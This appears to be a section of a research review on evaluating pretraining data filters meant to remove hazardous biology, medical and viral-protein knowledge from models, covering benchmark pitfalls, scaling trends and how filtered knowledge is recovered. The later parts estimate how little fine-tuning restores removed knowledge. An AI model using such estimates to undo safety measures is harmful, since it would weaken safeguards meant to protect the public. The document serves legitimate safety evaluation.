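A floor effect occurs when the unfiltered model already scores near chance, so a filter has little room to lower the score. On a four-option test, random guessing gets about 25% right. If the unfiltered model scores 27%, even a perfect filter can show a target effect of only about 2 points, and an experimenter could easily conclude that the filter did nothing.

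Rathi and Radford tried question tests on models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters, but even the unfiltered models scored too low to show whether filtering had any effect. They used loss at those sizes and kept the question tests for their largest models. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by training until their unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. It makes sense to train the unfiltered model first and check its scores before training the others.

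How far a score can fall also depends on how the test presents its questions. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance when the prompt included the answer options, but only 11 points above when it didn't. Their strong filter removed all 11 points. Once a filtered model scores at chance, the test can't show whether it has lost most of the target knowledge or all of it. Adding easier questions about the target domain would help, because a model with a little of that knowledge left would get some of them right.

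### Loss on target text

Loss can detect differences between models that are too weak to answer questions. Rathi and Radford measured it on PubMed articles for medicine, bioRxiv articles for neighbouring biology, and arXiv and PhilPapers articles for everything else. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to remove medical documents from the non-medical sets and vice versa, then removed unrelated tokens in another pass. Without this cleaning, non-medical text in the medical set would have made the effect of filtering on medicine look smaller.

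Even in a clean set, most tokens test general language ability. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve on any specialised domain mainly by learning general features of language, which a filtered model can learn from other text. When they switched off the module for a domain, the loss rose mostly on a few domain-specific tokens. Suppose 2% of the tokens in a test set depend on target knowledge, and filtering raises the loss on those tokens by 1 nat. The filtered model then gives those tokens only 37% of the probability the unfiltered model gave them, but the average loss rises by just 0.02 nats. Reporting the loss on domain-specific tokens separately would make the effect easier to see, as long as the experimenter chooses the tokens before comparing the models.

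Loss can also rise for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Scientific papers have their own layout and citation style, and a model trained on fewer papers will predict these less well. Roland and colleagues controlled for this by including ordinary arXiv papers, processed in the same way as the target-domain papers, in every model's training data.

Masking causes a different problem. A model trained with masking will have a high loss on the marked tokens even if it has learned something about them from context, so Rathi and Radford consider question-answering tests a fairer measure of whether masking removed a capability.

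The choice of measure can determine whether an experiment finds an effect. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, filtering raised the loss on viral proteins at every size, but it clearly affected mutation predictions only at the two largest sizes. Its effect on predicting which parts of a folded viral protein touch each other became clear at 150 million parameters.

### Multiple choice and its shortcuts

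A multiple-choice test is closer to what a developer cares about, but models can often guess the answer from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They also gave three larger models the options without the questions, and the models got 50% to 55% right. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.8%) correctly. O'Brien and colleagues called these shortcut questions and based their main multiple-choice results on the other 868.

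| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter in both stages | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Drop | 12.9 points | 24.2 points | 8.5 points |

Filtering had its largest effect on the shortcut questions, which is surprising because removing biology text should hardly matter if models answer them using only tricks such as picking the longest option. Perhaps models need some biology to see which option sounds right, or perhaps these questions are also easier for a model that knows the subject. Either way, excluding them makes the measured target effect smaller, so the 8.5-point drop is a conservative estimate.

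The other 868 questions still contain shortcuts, because a question stayed in if even one of the three models got it wrong. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total correct answers shows that the three got 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% of the 868 right without seeing the questions. The strongly filtered model, which did see the questions, scored about 35%, so its remaining 10 points above chance could come largely from clues in the options rather than from biology that the filter missed. The three models were much larger than the filtered one, though, and may be better at spotting such clues. An experimenter can check this by giving every arm the options without the questions.

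Models also need training on the multiple-choice format. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on 122,000 multiple-choice questions from standard collections, which raised accuracy on similar held-out questions from 23% to 66%. Before this training, a model could have scored poorly even on material it had learned. A filter that happened to remove many exam questions could therefore lower a model's target score without removing much knowledge.

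O'Brien and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment by giving practice questions to an unfiltered and a filtered model. The gap between the two on WMDP-Bio was 9.7 points before the practice and 9.8 points after it. The researchers think the models had already had enough practice from the instruction data in annealing.

The same practice raised LAMBADA scores by 9.7 points in the unfiltered model and 7.6 in the filtered one, while lowering MMLU by 2 to 3 points. LAMBADA is therefore a poor test of retained knowledge when arms have different mixes of training text, because a difference of a few points may only mean that one arm was trained on more text resembling the test.

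### Hiding the options

An experimenter can remove the clues in the options by not showing them. The model sees only the question, and the experimenter calculates how probable it finds each possible answer. For an answer $a$ of $k$ tokens to a question $q$, the score is

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \ln p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by $k$ stops long answers from losing just because they have more tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used this method on 1,076 WMDP-Bio questions, after excluding 197 that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

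This method penalises models that know a fact but would word it differently, so even good models score low. Llama 3.1 8B got 72.4% on the full test with the options shown, but 46.3% on this version. Gemma 3 4B had led O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model by 9 points, but both scored 36% on this version. A drop to chance here is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because knowing a good deal of biology raises the score only a little.

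The two versions also use different sets of questions, and the one with hidden options still includes many of the shortcut questions. To measure the effect of hiding the options, an experimenter should compare scores on the questions both versions share.

### Written answers

Testing a model on answers it writes itself comes closest to how people would use it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat, then asked them health questions people often search for online. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct. Models trained with token filtering were about a tenth as likely as the unfiltered model to answer correctly. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect. On instructions unrelated to medicine, all the models did about equally well.

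Written answers can reveal ignorance that other formats miss. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the model trained with hidden medical tokens began with "Yes", which would have been marked correct on a yes-or-no test. It then recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lungs out of sunlight.

But written answers also depend on writing ability. On health questions, the token-filtered models were a quarter to a third as coherent and relevant as the unfiltered one, and some answers repeated the same phrase over and over. Some of the drop in correctness may therefore come from trouble writing about medicine at all, rather than from missing facts. The judge can also make mistakes, so a person with medical knowledge should check a sample of its grades. This format also works only if the unfiltered model can write good answers, which rules out most small models.

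### Anthropic's experiment and normalising by chance

Chen and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic shows how much the interpretation of a result can depend on how researchers report it. They began by comparing several classifiers of text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Another was the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of what to flag. They also tried a simple word-based classifier, a list of suspicious names, and a method that flags a document if a model specialised in harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does.

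The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to MMLU questions in biology and chemistry, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of the same model that doesn't refuse requests. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. The prompted Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training collection, so they used the small model.

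For each pair of models, Chen and colleagues drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of documents. They tried three filters at several thresholds: the fine-tuned classifier alone, that classifier with the list of names, and that classifier followed by a prompted one. Adding the names didn't consistently help. They suspect the two-step filter failed because real training documents differ too much from the generated ones on which the prompted classifier had done so well.

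The drop in WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% came from the fine-tuned classifier at the threshold they chose. It is only 2.9 points, but the unfiltered model was just 8.7 points above chance. If $a_U$ and $a_F$ are the accuracies of the unfiltered and filtered models and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, the share of above-chance performance that remains is

$$\frac{a_F - c}{a_U - c} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 0.67.$$

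In O'Brien and colleagues' results, the strong filter lowered scores by 12.9, 24.2 and 8.5 points. Normalised in this way, the drops are similar, at 46%, 50% and 47% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. By this measure, the filter removed about half of the detectable performance on both the shortcut questions and the others.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the unfiltered model is close to chance. A drop from 27% to 26% would count as losing half of the margin over chance, though a one-point change is often noise. Chen and colleagues give an error of 0.4 points for each accuracy without defining it, but it looks too small to include the variation from the choice of test questions. WMDP has 3,668 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 0.8 points. With that error, the share removed could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. It is best to report both raw accuracies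 alongside the ratio.

At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any test of retained capabilities. The tests covered biology and chemistry questions from MMLU, MMLU as a whole, mathematics, prose and code. Mathematics scores rose at some of the other thresholds and fell at others, which suggests noise. But the researchers chose the filter and threshold after seeing these results, so the lack of a significant drop may be partly luck. Training a new pair of models at that threshold would test whether the result holds.

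For prose and code, they used perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$ nats. Their score was 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's, so a score of 1 means no change. This scale can make substantial harm to the model look tiny. If filtering raises the loss by 0.02 nats, which would be a large increase for a model like O'Brien and colleagues', the score is still 0.98.

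### Matching the target test to the filter

WMDP covers only part of what Chen and colleagues' filter was meant to remove. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making trained models forget. The benchmark has no section on radiological or nuclear weapons, so we can infer little about those subjects from the result.

Both experiments also developed their filters using material related to the test questions. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers using documents generated from WMDP questions, then tested the models on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from a collection that includes the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. Filters developed this way should be especially good at removing the material the test covers. The target effect might be smaller on questions written by people who had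 never seen the filter or the papers.

Sometimes a test instead covers facts that the filter was never designed to catch. *SHRED* (2026), another paper on forgetting, compared the correct answers in WMDP with the collections of harmful text that accompany the benchmark. For biology, 92.9% of the answers shared at least one long word with the collection, but for cybersecurity only 46.1% did. Many of the matches were coincidences, and the paper concludes that a substantial fraction of the questions depend on knowledge that isn't in the collections. Filtering out documents that resemble the collections may leave the answers to those questions in the training data.

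### Choosing retained tests

Tests of retained capabilities should include the fields closest to the target, where a filter is most likely to remove harmless text by mistake. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in biology and chemistry. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, removing medical tokens slightly lowered scores on MMLU's biology questions but not on its questions about other sciences or the humanities. Tests in more distant subjects are also useful, since a drop there would suggest a general problem, such as less varied training text or a failed run.

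Experimenters have to decide in advance which subjects belong to the target. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions to test retained knowledge close to the target, and its 53 subjects outside biology to test more distant knowledge. They left virology and medical genetics out of both tests because those subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. Rathi and Radford, who wanted to remove medical knowledge, counted both subjects as part of the target. An experimenter who assigned such subjects after seeing the results could make almost any filter look precise by counting a subject as target if its score fell and as retained if it didn't.

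A good average score can hide a large drop in one subject. MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, or roughly 250 per subject. If a filter lowered the score in one average-sized subject by 20 points, the overall score would fall by less than 0.4 points, which is easily mistaken for noise.

Reporting each subject separately helps, but 250 questions are only enough to detect large drops in score. For models that get about half the questions right, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 4.5 points, so a drop would have to be about 12 points to have a good chance of being detected. Reliably detecting a 2-point drop would take about 10,000 questions, or somewhat fewer if the analysis pairs the two models' answers to each question. A developer who cares about harmless microbiology, for example, will probably need to write a much larger microbiology test or measure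 loss on a large set of microbiology papers. Showing that any drop is negligible would also take an equivalence test and enough training runs.

Averages can also hide variation in the target effect. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein models, rank correlation for mutation effects fell by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of laboratory measurements. The average drop was 0.342 in the six sets from one family of viruses and only about 0.07 in the other 25, including nine sets from another family where it was 0.018. The family with six sets also accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in loss, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences.

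This is partly another floor effect. The unfiltered model predicted proteins from that family best, so its performance there had the most room to fall. Filtering tended to change performance less where the unfiltered model did poorly. The average could therefore badly mislead a developer worried about one family.

### When a low score means missing knowledge

A model can score low on the target test because it lacks the knowledge, because something prevents it from using the knowledge, or because it can't do the task at all. Supplying the answer in the prompt helps distinguish these cases. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included the relevant abstract, so they could evidently do the task and lacked only the information. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, so their low scores without it are weak evidence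 that they lack the knowledge.

Researchers can also check whether a model lacks knowledge or only suppresses it by training it further, because suppressed knowledge tends to return faster than a model could learn it from scratch. Roland and colleagues briefly trained each of their models on about half a million tokens of target text per domain. A model that had been made to forget after pretraining recovered most of its lost performance, while the filtered models recovered much less.

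Rathi and Radford found a similar difference, even though the initial scores suggested the opposite. After an unlearning procedure, a model's loss on medical text was about three times as high as that of the model trained with hidden tokens, but it fell steeply within a few steps of training on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed about a thirteenth as much text as the model with hidden tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model.

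The unfiltered model should get the same extra training as the filtered one, because otherwise improvement from general practice at the task can be mistaken for recovered knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues further trained their largest models to predict mutation effects using only non-viral proteins. This raised the filtered model's score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two narrowed only from about 0.116 to 0.091, or by roughly a fifth.

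Slow recovery still does not prove that the knowledge is missing. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that how quickly O'Brien and colleagues' models recover depends on details of the fine-tuning set-up unrelated to what the models know. Changing these details was enough to erase or reverse the filtered model's advantage in short runs.

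The training data can provide more direct evidence. *MAPLE* (2026) tests factual knowledge using only facts confirmed to appear in the public pretraining data of the model OLMo 2. If OLMo 2 gets a question wrong, the reason isn't that the fact was missing from its data. A filtering ablation can go further, because the experimenter has both the filtered and the unfiltered data and can search each for the answer to every target question. They can then compare how far scores drop on questions whose answers the filter removed completely and on questions whose answers it left in. If the filter works by removing knowledge, the drop should be much larger on the first group. A similar drop on both would suggest that the filtered model is weaker in the subject generally, or that the search missed other text from which the unfiltered model had learned the answers.

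## Whether the target effect persists as models grow

Three groups have trained matched models on filtered and unfiltered data at several sizes, and all three found a larger target effect in larger models. None trained a model with more than 5 billion parameters.

| | Rathi and Radford | Roland and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Language | Language | Protein |
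| Data removed | Medicine | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code | Viral proteins |
| Parameters | 61 million to 1.8 billion (6 sizes) | 50 million to 5 billion (7 sizes) | 8 million to 3 billion (5 sizes) |
| Training tokens | About 20 per parameter | About 20 per parameter | 315 billion at every size |
| Compute, largest against smallest | About 890 times | About 10,000 times | About 375 times |

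If the training data grows along with the model, a wider gap could come from the model's size or from the extra data. Roland and colleagues kept each target subject at 0.25% of the general text, so their unfiltered models had about 2.4 million tokens on each subject at the smallest size and about 250 million at the largest. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens, so differences between their larger and smaller models come from size alone, apart from chance.

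### The protein ladder

Maiwald and colleagues tested all their models on the same 5,161 held-out viral proteins. One of their filters removed every viral protein, which made up 0.9% of the training sequences. A wider filter also removed non-viral proteins with similar sequences, for a total of 4.8%.

| Parameters | Rise in viral loss, viral proteins removed | Rise in viral loss, similar proteins removed too | Drop in correlation for mutation effects, viral proteins removed |
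|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 nats | 0.007 nats | −0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.161 | 0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.259 | 0.124 |

These averages are lower than the 0.36 to 0.44 nats given earlier for 650 million parameters, because those figures were for viruses that infect humans, where filtering had its largest effect.

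Each model was trained only once, so the gap at 8 million parameters could easily be chance. The gap at 3 billion is around 30 to 40 times as large. A gap of 0.259 nats means that the filtered model gives the correct amino acid about 23% less probability than the unfiltered one, on a geometric average. From 35 million parameters upwards, each model is a little over four times as large as the one before. With each increase in size, the narrower filter's gap grew by about 0.05 nats, while the wider filter's gap grew by 0.066, 0.075 and then 0.097 nats.

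The gap also widened with longer training at a fixed size. The researchers saved their 650-million-parameter models every 25,000 steps and tested them on a separate set of proteins. The wider filter's gap rose from 0.058 nats at 25,000 steps to 0.147 at 150,000, when training ended. The gap was still growing over the last third of training, when the unfiltered model's viral loss fell by 0.037 nats and the filtered model's by 0.010. ESM-2, the model family whose design they copied, was trained for 500,000 steps.

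More parameters and more training each widened the gap separately, and a frontier model has more of both. The separate effect of parameters also makes it less likely that the trend in the language ladders comes only from their larger training sets.

This is also the only ladder that measured a practical task at several sizes, since the other two used loss. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, correlation with laboratory measurements of viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for the filtered models. With only 31 sets of measurements, the true percentage could be anywhere from 13% to 60%, but even at 60%, filtered models would gain much less from scale on this task.

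### The compute ratio and the slowdown

The two language studies express the target effect in terms of training compute. Let $L_U(C)$ be the unfiltered model's loss on target text after training compute $C$. If a filtered model trained with compute $C$ has loss $L_F$, its compute ratio is

$$r = \frac{L_U^{-1}(L_F)}{C},$$

where $L_U^{-1}(L_F)$ is the compute at which the unfiltered model reached the same loss. The slowdown is the inverse, $1/r$. A compute ratio of 0.5 is a slowdown of 2.

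Rathi and Radford found that, at 1.8 billion parameters, hiding medical tokens produced about a 7,000-fold slowdown, while discarding medical documents produced about a 30-fold one. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

Roland and colleagues also found that the gap widened with model size. They trained filtered models on general text and virology, then tested them on the three subjects they had left out. They ran three seeds at each size up to 800 million parameters, but only one each at 2 billion and 5 billion. They describe the research as preliminary and say Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

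The paper plots filtering's compute ratios by model size but doesn't tabulate them. An appendix gives ratios at 200 million parameters for two methods that closely tracked filtering at every size. The ratio was 0.69 for the paper's detachable modules and 0.61 for small adapters added to a filtered model. These correspond to slowdowns of about 1.5 times, far smaller than 30 or 7,000.

Much of the difference comes from how the two groups build the reference curve. Roland and colleagues record one unfiltered model's loss about 100 times during training and fit a curve through the measurements, which shows how far through its training a model of the same size matched the filtered model's loss. Rathi and Radford draw a curve through fully trained unfiltered models of different sizes, which shows how much smaller such a model would be if it had the same loss as the filtered one. The same losses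 can therefore give quite different slowdowns under the two methods.

The test text differs too. Rathi and Radford removed non-medical tokens from their medical test set, while Roland and colleagues averaged over whole papers, in which most tokens have little to do with the subject. The unfiltered models in Roland and colleagues' study were also trained on rather little text about each subject, so there was less for filtering to remove.

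We can make the protein results roughly comparable to Roland and colleagues'. The unfiltered 650-million-parameter model finished with a viral loss of 2.189 nats on the separate test set. If its loss followed one power law throughout training, with the slope it had in the last third, the compute ratio was about 0.3 with the narrower filter and 0.2 with the wider one, or slowdowns of about 3 and 5 times. These estimates are rough because the true curve was probably steeper early on.

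### How a moderate gap becomes a multiple of thousands

Suppose the unfiltered model's loss follows a power law with no lower limit, $L_U(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha}$. Then the slowdown is

$$\frac{1}{r} = \left(\frac{L_F}{L_U}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Loss falls slowly with compute, so $\alpha$ is small and the power $1/\alpha$ is large. With an exponent of 0.05, the formula raises the ratio of the losses to the 20th power, so a 10% higher loss becomes a slowdown of about 7× and a 56% higher loss becomes one of about 7,000×. The table shows how much the slowdown depends on the exponent.

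| Exponent $\alpha$ | Slowdown if loss is 10% higher | Extra loss behind a slowdown of 30 | Extra loss behind a slowdown of 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 24 | 11% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 7 | 19% | 56% |
| 0.10 | 2.6 | 41% | 142% |

With an exponent of 0.05, hiding tokens produces about three times the gap in medical loss that discarding documents does, and 230 times the slowdown.

Growth with size looks just as dramatic in these units. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models' medical loss also improved with compute, but along a shallower slope. If the filtered loss follows $B\,C^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$, the slowdown grows in proportion to

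$$C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

If the scaling exponents were 0.05 without filtering and 0.04 with it, a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the slowdown by 2.5 but raise the ratio of filtered to unfiltered loss by less than 5%. Both figures describe the same models, so anyone comparing papers should look for the losses as well as the slowdown.

The figure of 7,000 also seems to lie outside the range the experiment covered. The largest model used about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by the standard estimate. Dividing by 7,000 gives 5.7 × 10¹⁶, enough to train a compute-optimal model with about 22 million parameters. The smallest unfiltered model had 61 million and took about eight times that much compute. Rathi and Radford must have extrapolated the curve below the smallest model to get the figure, and a small error in the slope there would change it a lot. The slowdown of 30 is more reliable because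 it corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, well within the tested range.

The same arithmetic limits how much of the slowdown can have come from increasing model size. The filtered models' medical loss kept falling with size, so the 61-million-parameter model had a higher loss than the largest one. Its slowdown must already have been at least 8.

### Slowdown and usable knowledge

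At a slowdown of 7,000, the filtered model has the same average loss on medical text as a 22-million-parameter model, but it may be more useful for medicine because its loss has a different cause. The small model is bad at language in general, while the filtered model writes fluently about other subjects and fails on medical terms and facts. If a user supplied those facts in the prompt, the filtered model could probably do much more with them than the small model could. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were able to use information supplied this way.

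Part of the measured loss also comes from unfamiliar words. A model trained with hidden tokens never saw most medical terms, and the test set consists largely of such terms. The document-filtered model was trained on many of them in documents that the filter kept. Most developers filter whole documents, so 30 is probably the more relevant figure for them.

The exam results show that the multiple is a poor guide to scores. Rathi and Radford tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The unfiltered model did clearly better than the filtered ones, which all scored near chance. The token-filtered models did somewhat worse than the document-filtered one on the US questions, but nothing in the scores suggests a 230-fold difference. Scores so close to chance have little room to fall, however, which would hide part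 of any gap.

Further training on medical text separated the models better. The model trained with hidden tokens needed around nine times as much text as the document-filtered model to match the unfiltered model's loss, which is a substantial advantage but again far smaller than the ratio of the slowdowns.

A slowdown is also a poor guide to how much training it would take to restore the knowledge. It is calculated by comparing whole training runs on ordinary text, only a small part of which is target material. Someone restoring the knowledge can start from a model that already knows the language and train it on target text alone.

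The multiple is still useful for comparing arms within one study, because every arm shares the same reference curve. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that waiting until 40% of the way through training to mask medical tokens made the slowdown about ten times smaller. With an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold change in slowdown corresponds to a difference of about 12% in loss, which is large enough to matter to a developer who hopes to filter only the later stages of training.

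### Why the gap might widen

Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general features of language. They speculate that the trend occurs because larger models have already learned most of those features, and more of their improvement on a subject comes from facts found only in text about it. The filtered model can't learn those facts from other text, so it falls further behind.

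If this is right, filtered models should keep improving on the target as they grow, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. The protein models fit this prediction, since their loss on viral proteins fell with size both with and without the filter, but fell further without it. At predicting mutation effects, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and 99% as much on non-viral proteins.

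The gap should also be widest for the material that the unfiltered model has learned best. Maiwald and colleagues checked this across 30 groups of viral proteins, nearly all of them single families. The lower the unfiltered model's loss on a group, the more filtering tended to raise it, with a rank correlation of −0.51 at 650 million parameters and −0.52 at 3 billion. They measured the unfiltered loss and the increase on separate halves of each group's proteins, so that sampling noise alone could not create the correlation. The result supports the explanation but leaves most of the variation between groups unexplained.

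The family that accounts for about three quarters of the rise in loss on viral proteins fits the pattern. The unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.05 nats on this family, compared with 1.64 on the family with the next lowest loss. The family supplied 926 of the 5,161 test proteins. These figures imply that filtering raised the loss by about 0.7 nats per protein in that family and by an average of about 0.05 nats in the others.

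This makes the trend in the average less impressive than it looks. The proposed explanation is somewhat encouraging, because it predicts that a gap will open in other families once an unfiltered model is large enough to learn them well. Researchers could test this by extending the ladder to larger models and checking whether the families on which the unfiltered model has the next lowest loss are the next to show a large gap.

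Maiwald and colleagues also tested two narrower filters at 650 million parameters, training one model without proteins from viral families that infect humans and another without those that infect any eukaryote. Loss rose mainly on the removed families and changed little on the viral families they had kept. This suggests that what a model learns about one family doesn't transfer easily to another, since the retained families would otherwise have made up for much of the missing data. The filter for human-infecting families removed only 0.11% of sequences but produced a gap of 0.102 nats, nearly two thirds of the widest filter's 0.161.

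But removing the similar non-viral proteins accounted for a larger share of the wider filter's effect as models grew. The narrower filter in the table above left these proteins in the training data, and the wider one removed them. Removing them made no detectable difference in the two smallest models, but it accounted for 14% of the wider filter's effect at 150 million parameters, 22% at 650 million, and 33% at 3 billion.

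Larger protein models were apparently better at learning about viral proteins from their non-viral relatives. This reduced the narrower filter's effect, but the effect still grew with model size. Large language models might likewise learn more about the target domain from harmless biology papers than small ones would, which suggests that experiments on small models will underrate the benefit of a wide filter.

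Under this explanation, the gap could still stop growing or shrink. Once the unfiltered model has learned nearly everything its target text can teach, it has little left to gain, and the filtered model may start to catch up by working out facts from related material. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could reverse in very large models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples the filter misses. The main results of the three ladders show no such reversal, but the ladders don't include models large enough to rule it out.

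### The cost of recovering the knowledge

Maiwald and colleagues also measured how much further training on the removed proteins filtered models needed to match unfiltered models of the same size. They tested the models only at intervals, so each result is a range. The table gives results for the wider filter on the slowest group to recover, which consists of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. The token counts and shares are calculated from the researchers' step counts.

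| Parameters | Compute to recover (10¹⁸ FLOPs) | Tokens to recover | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under 0.04 | Under 0.13 billion | Under 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.26 to 0.39 billion | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.92 to 1.05 billion | 0.29% to 0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 0.79 to 1.31 billion | 0.25% to 0.42% |

The absolute cost rises with model size, but recovery at 3 billion parameters still took at most 20 hours on one H100 GPU, which the researchers price at under $80. That figure excludes the cost of finding suitable data, which is low for proteins because most sequences are public but could be much higher for other subjects.

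Compute alone seems unlikely to make the cost a substantial obstacle for much larger models, although Maiwald and colleagues suggest the cost could become one. In their results, the ranges for the number of tokens needed at 650 million and 3 billion parameters overlap, so that number may not have risen. The cost rose mainly because each token takes about four times as much compute in the larger model. If the number of tokens stayed near one billion, the cost for a 300-billion-parameter model would be roughly $5,000 to $8,000, which many groups could afford.

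Larger models improved more per step of further training, but they also started further behind. The researchers had expected larger models to need fewer tokens, but found that up to 650 million parameters, the wider starting gap outweighed the faster learning. On mutation effects, the number of tokens needed kept rising, from between 0.13 and 0.26 billion at 650 million parameters to between 0.26 and 0.39 billion at 3 billion.

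However, a wider gap doesn't always take more compute to close, so the size of the target effect is an unreliable guide to how long it will last. At 650 million parameters, the human-infecting group had by far the largest gap but recovered by the first test, after at most 0.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The bacterial viruses and unclassified viruses had a much smaller gap and took about seven times as much compute to recover.

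Roland and colleagues tested recovery with the same half a million tokens per subject at every model size, and larger filtered models recovered less of the lost performance. But the sample was about 22% as large as the unfiltered model's training text on the subject at 50 million parameters, and only 0.2% as large at 5 billion. Recovery would probably look weaker at larger sizes under this test even if filtering became no more durable, and the researchers say they expected the trend for this reason. The test shows that a small, fixed amount of text restores less of the lost performance in a larger model, but not how much text full recovery would take.

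### Recovery as a share of pretraining

The two studies that measured full recovery conflict on how much training it takes relative to pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as models grew, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose and noted the contradiction.

The token budgets could explain why the two studies' results differ. If recovery takes $R$ tokens and pretraining took $D$, recovery takes $R/D$ as many tokens as pretraining. The ratio for compute is about the same, because a given model uses roughly as much compute per token in both stages. Maiwald and colleagues kept $D$ at 315 billion, so any rise in $R$ raises the ratio. Rathi and Radford increased $D$ in proportion to model size, so the ratio falls unless $R$ grows at least as fast as the model. Both results would therefore follow if larger models needed more tokens to recover, but fewer per parameter.

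The protein figures fit this. As the models grew 20 times larger, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, the tokens needed for recovery rose between 2 and 5 times. A compute-optimal budget would have been about 3 billion tokens for the smaller model and 60 billion for the larger. Measured against those budgets, the share of pretraining needed for recovery would have fallen with model size instead of rising, from 9% to 13% for the smaller model to 1.3% to 2.2% for the larger.

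That calculation assumes that recovery would take as many tokens after a much shorter pretraining run, which is unlikely. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew throughout training at the sizes where the researchers tracked it, so the unfiltered model would have been easier to match after less pretraining. The 150-million-parameter model trained on about 100 times its compute-optimal budget, so its budget would have shrunk most, and the number of tokens it needed for recovery would probably have fallen most too. The share might then have fallen less steeply with size, or not at all.

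The studies also differ in how they ran the further training. Rathi and Radford chose the settings that gave the fastest recovery at each size, while Maiwald and colleagues used the same settings throughout. If Maiwald and colleagues' settings suited small models better, the larger ones would have seemed harder to restore than they were. This is a real concern because Rosati and colleagues found that such details can erase or reverse a filtered model's apparent advantage.

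Retraining the filtered and unfiltered protein models at 150 million and 650 million parameters, with 20 tokens per parameter, would help resolve the disagreement and take only about 2% of the compute of one of the 3-billion-parameter runs. If recovery then took a smaller share of pretraining at 650 million than at 150 million, the token budget would be the likely reason for the disagreement. If the share still rose, the next step would be to check the training settings and whether protein models behave differently from text models.

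## Whether the collateral cost stays small as models grow

A filter whose effect on the target grows with model size is less attractive if its damage to the retained domain grows too. In all three size ladders, filtered models of every size kept nearly all of their performance outside the target. But in two of the ladders the filters removed little text, and most of the tests would have missed a modest loss. Studies of quality filters, which remove junk instead of hazards, also give some reason for caution, because they find that large models can learn from text that makes small models worse.

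### What the size ladders found

In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats at any size, and the correlation with laboratory measurements of non-viral mutations by less than 0.009. The two largest filtered models were 0.6 to 0.7 points better than unfiltered ones at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch. That gain may be chance, since the change ranged from −0.57 to +0.73 points across the four filters tried at 650 million parameters.

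The loss test could detect damage to performance on non-viral proteins. Fine-tuning the filtered 650-million-parameter models on viral proteins to undo the filter raised their non-viral loss by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, more than filtering had.

The wider filter's effect on non-viral proteins also shrank during training. At 650 million parameters, the filter raised loss on about 246,000 non-viral proteins by 0.005 nats early in training but by only 0.002 by the end, even as the gap on viral proteins widened.

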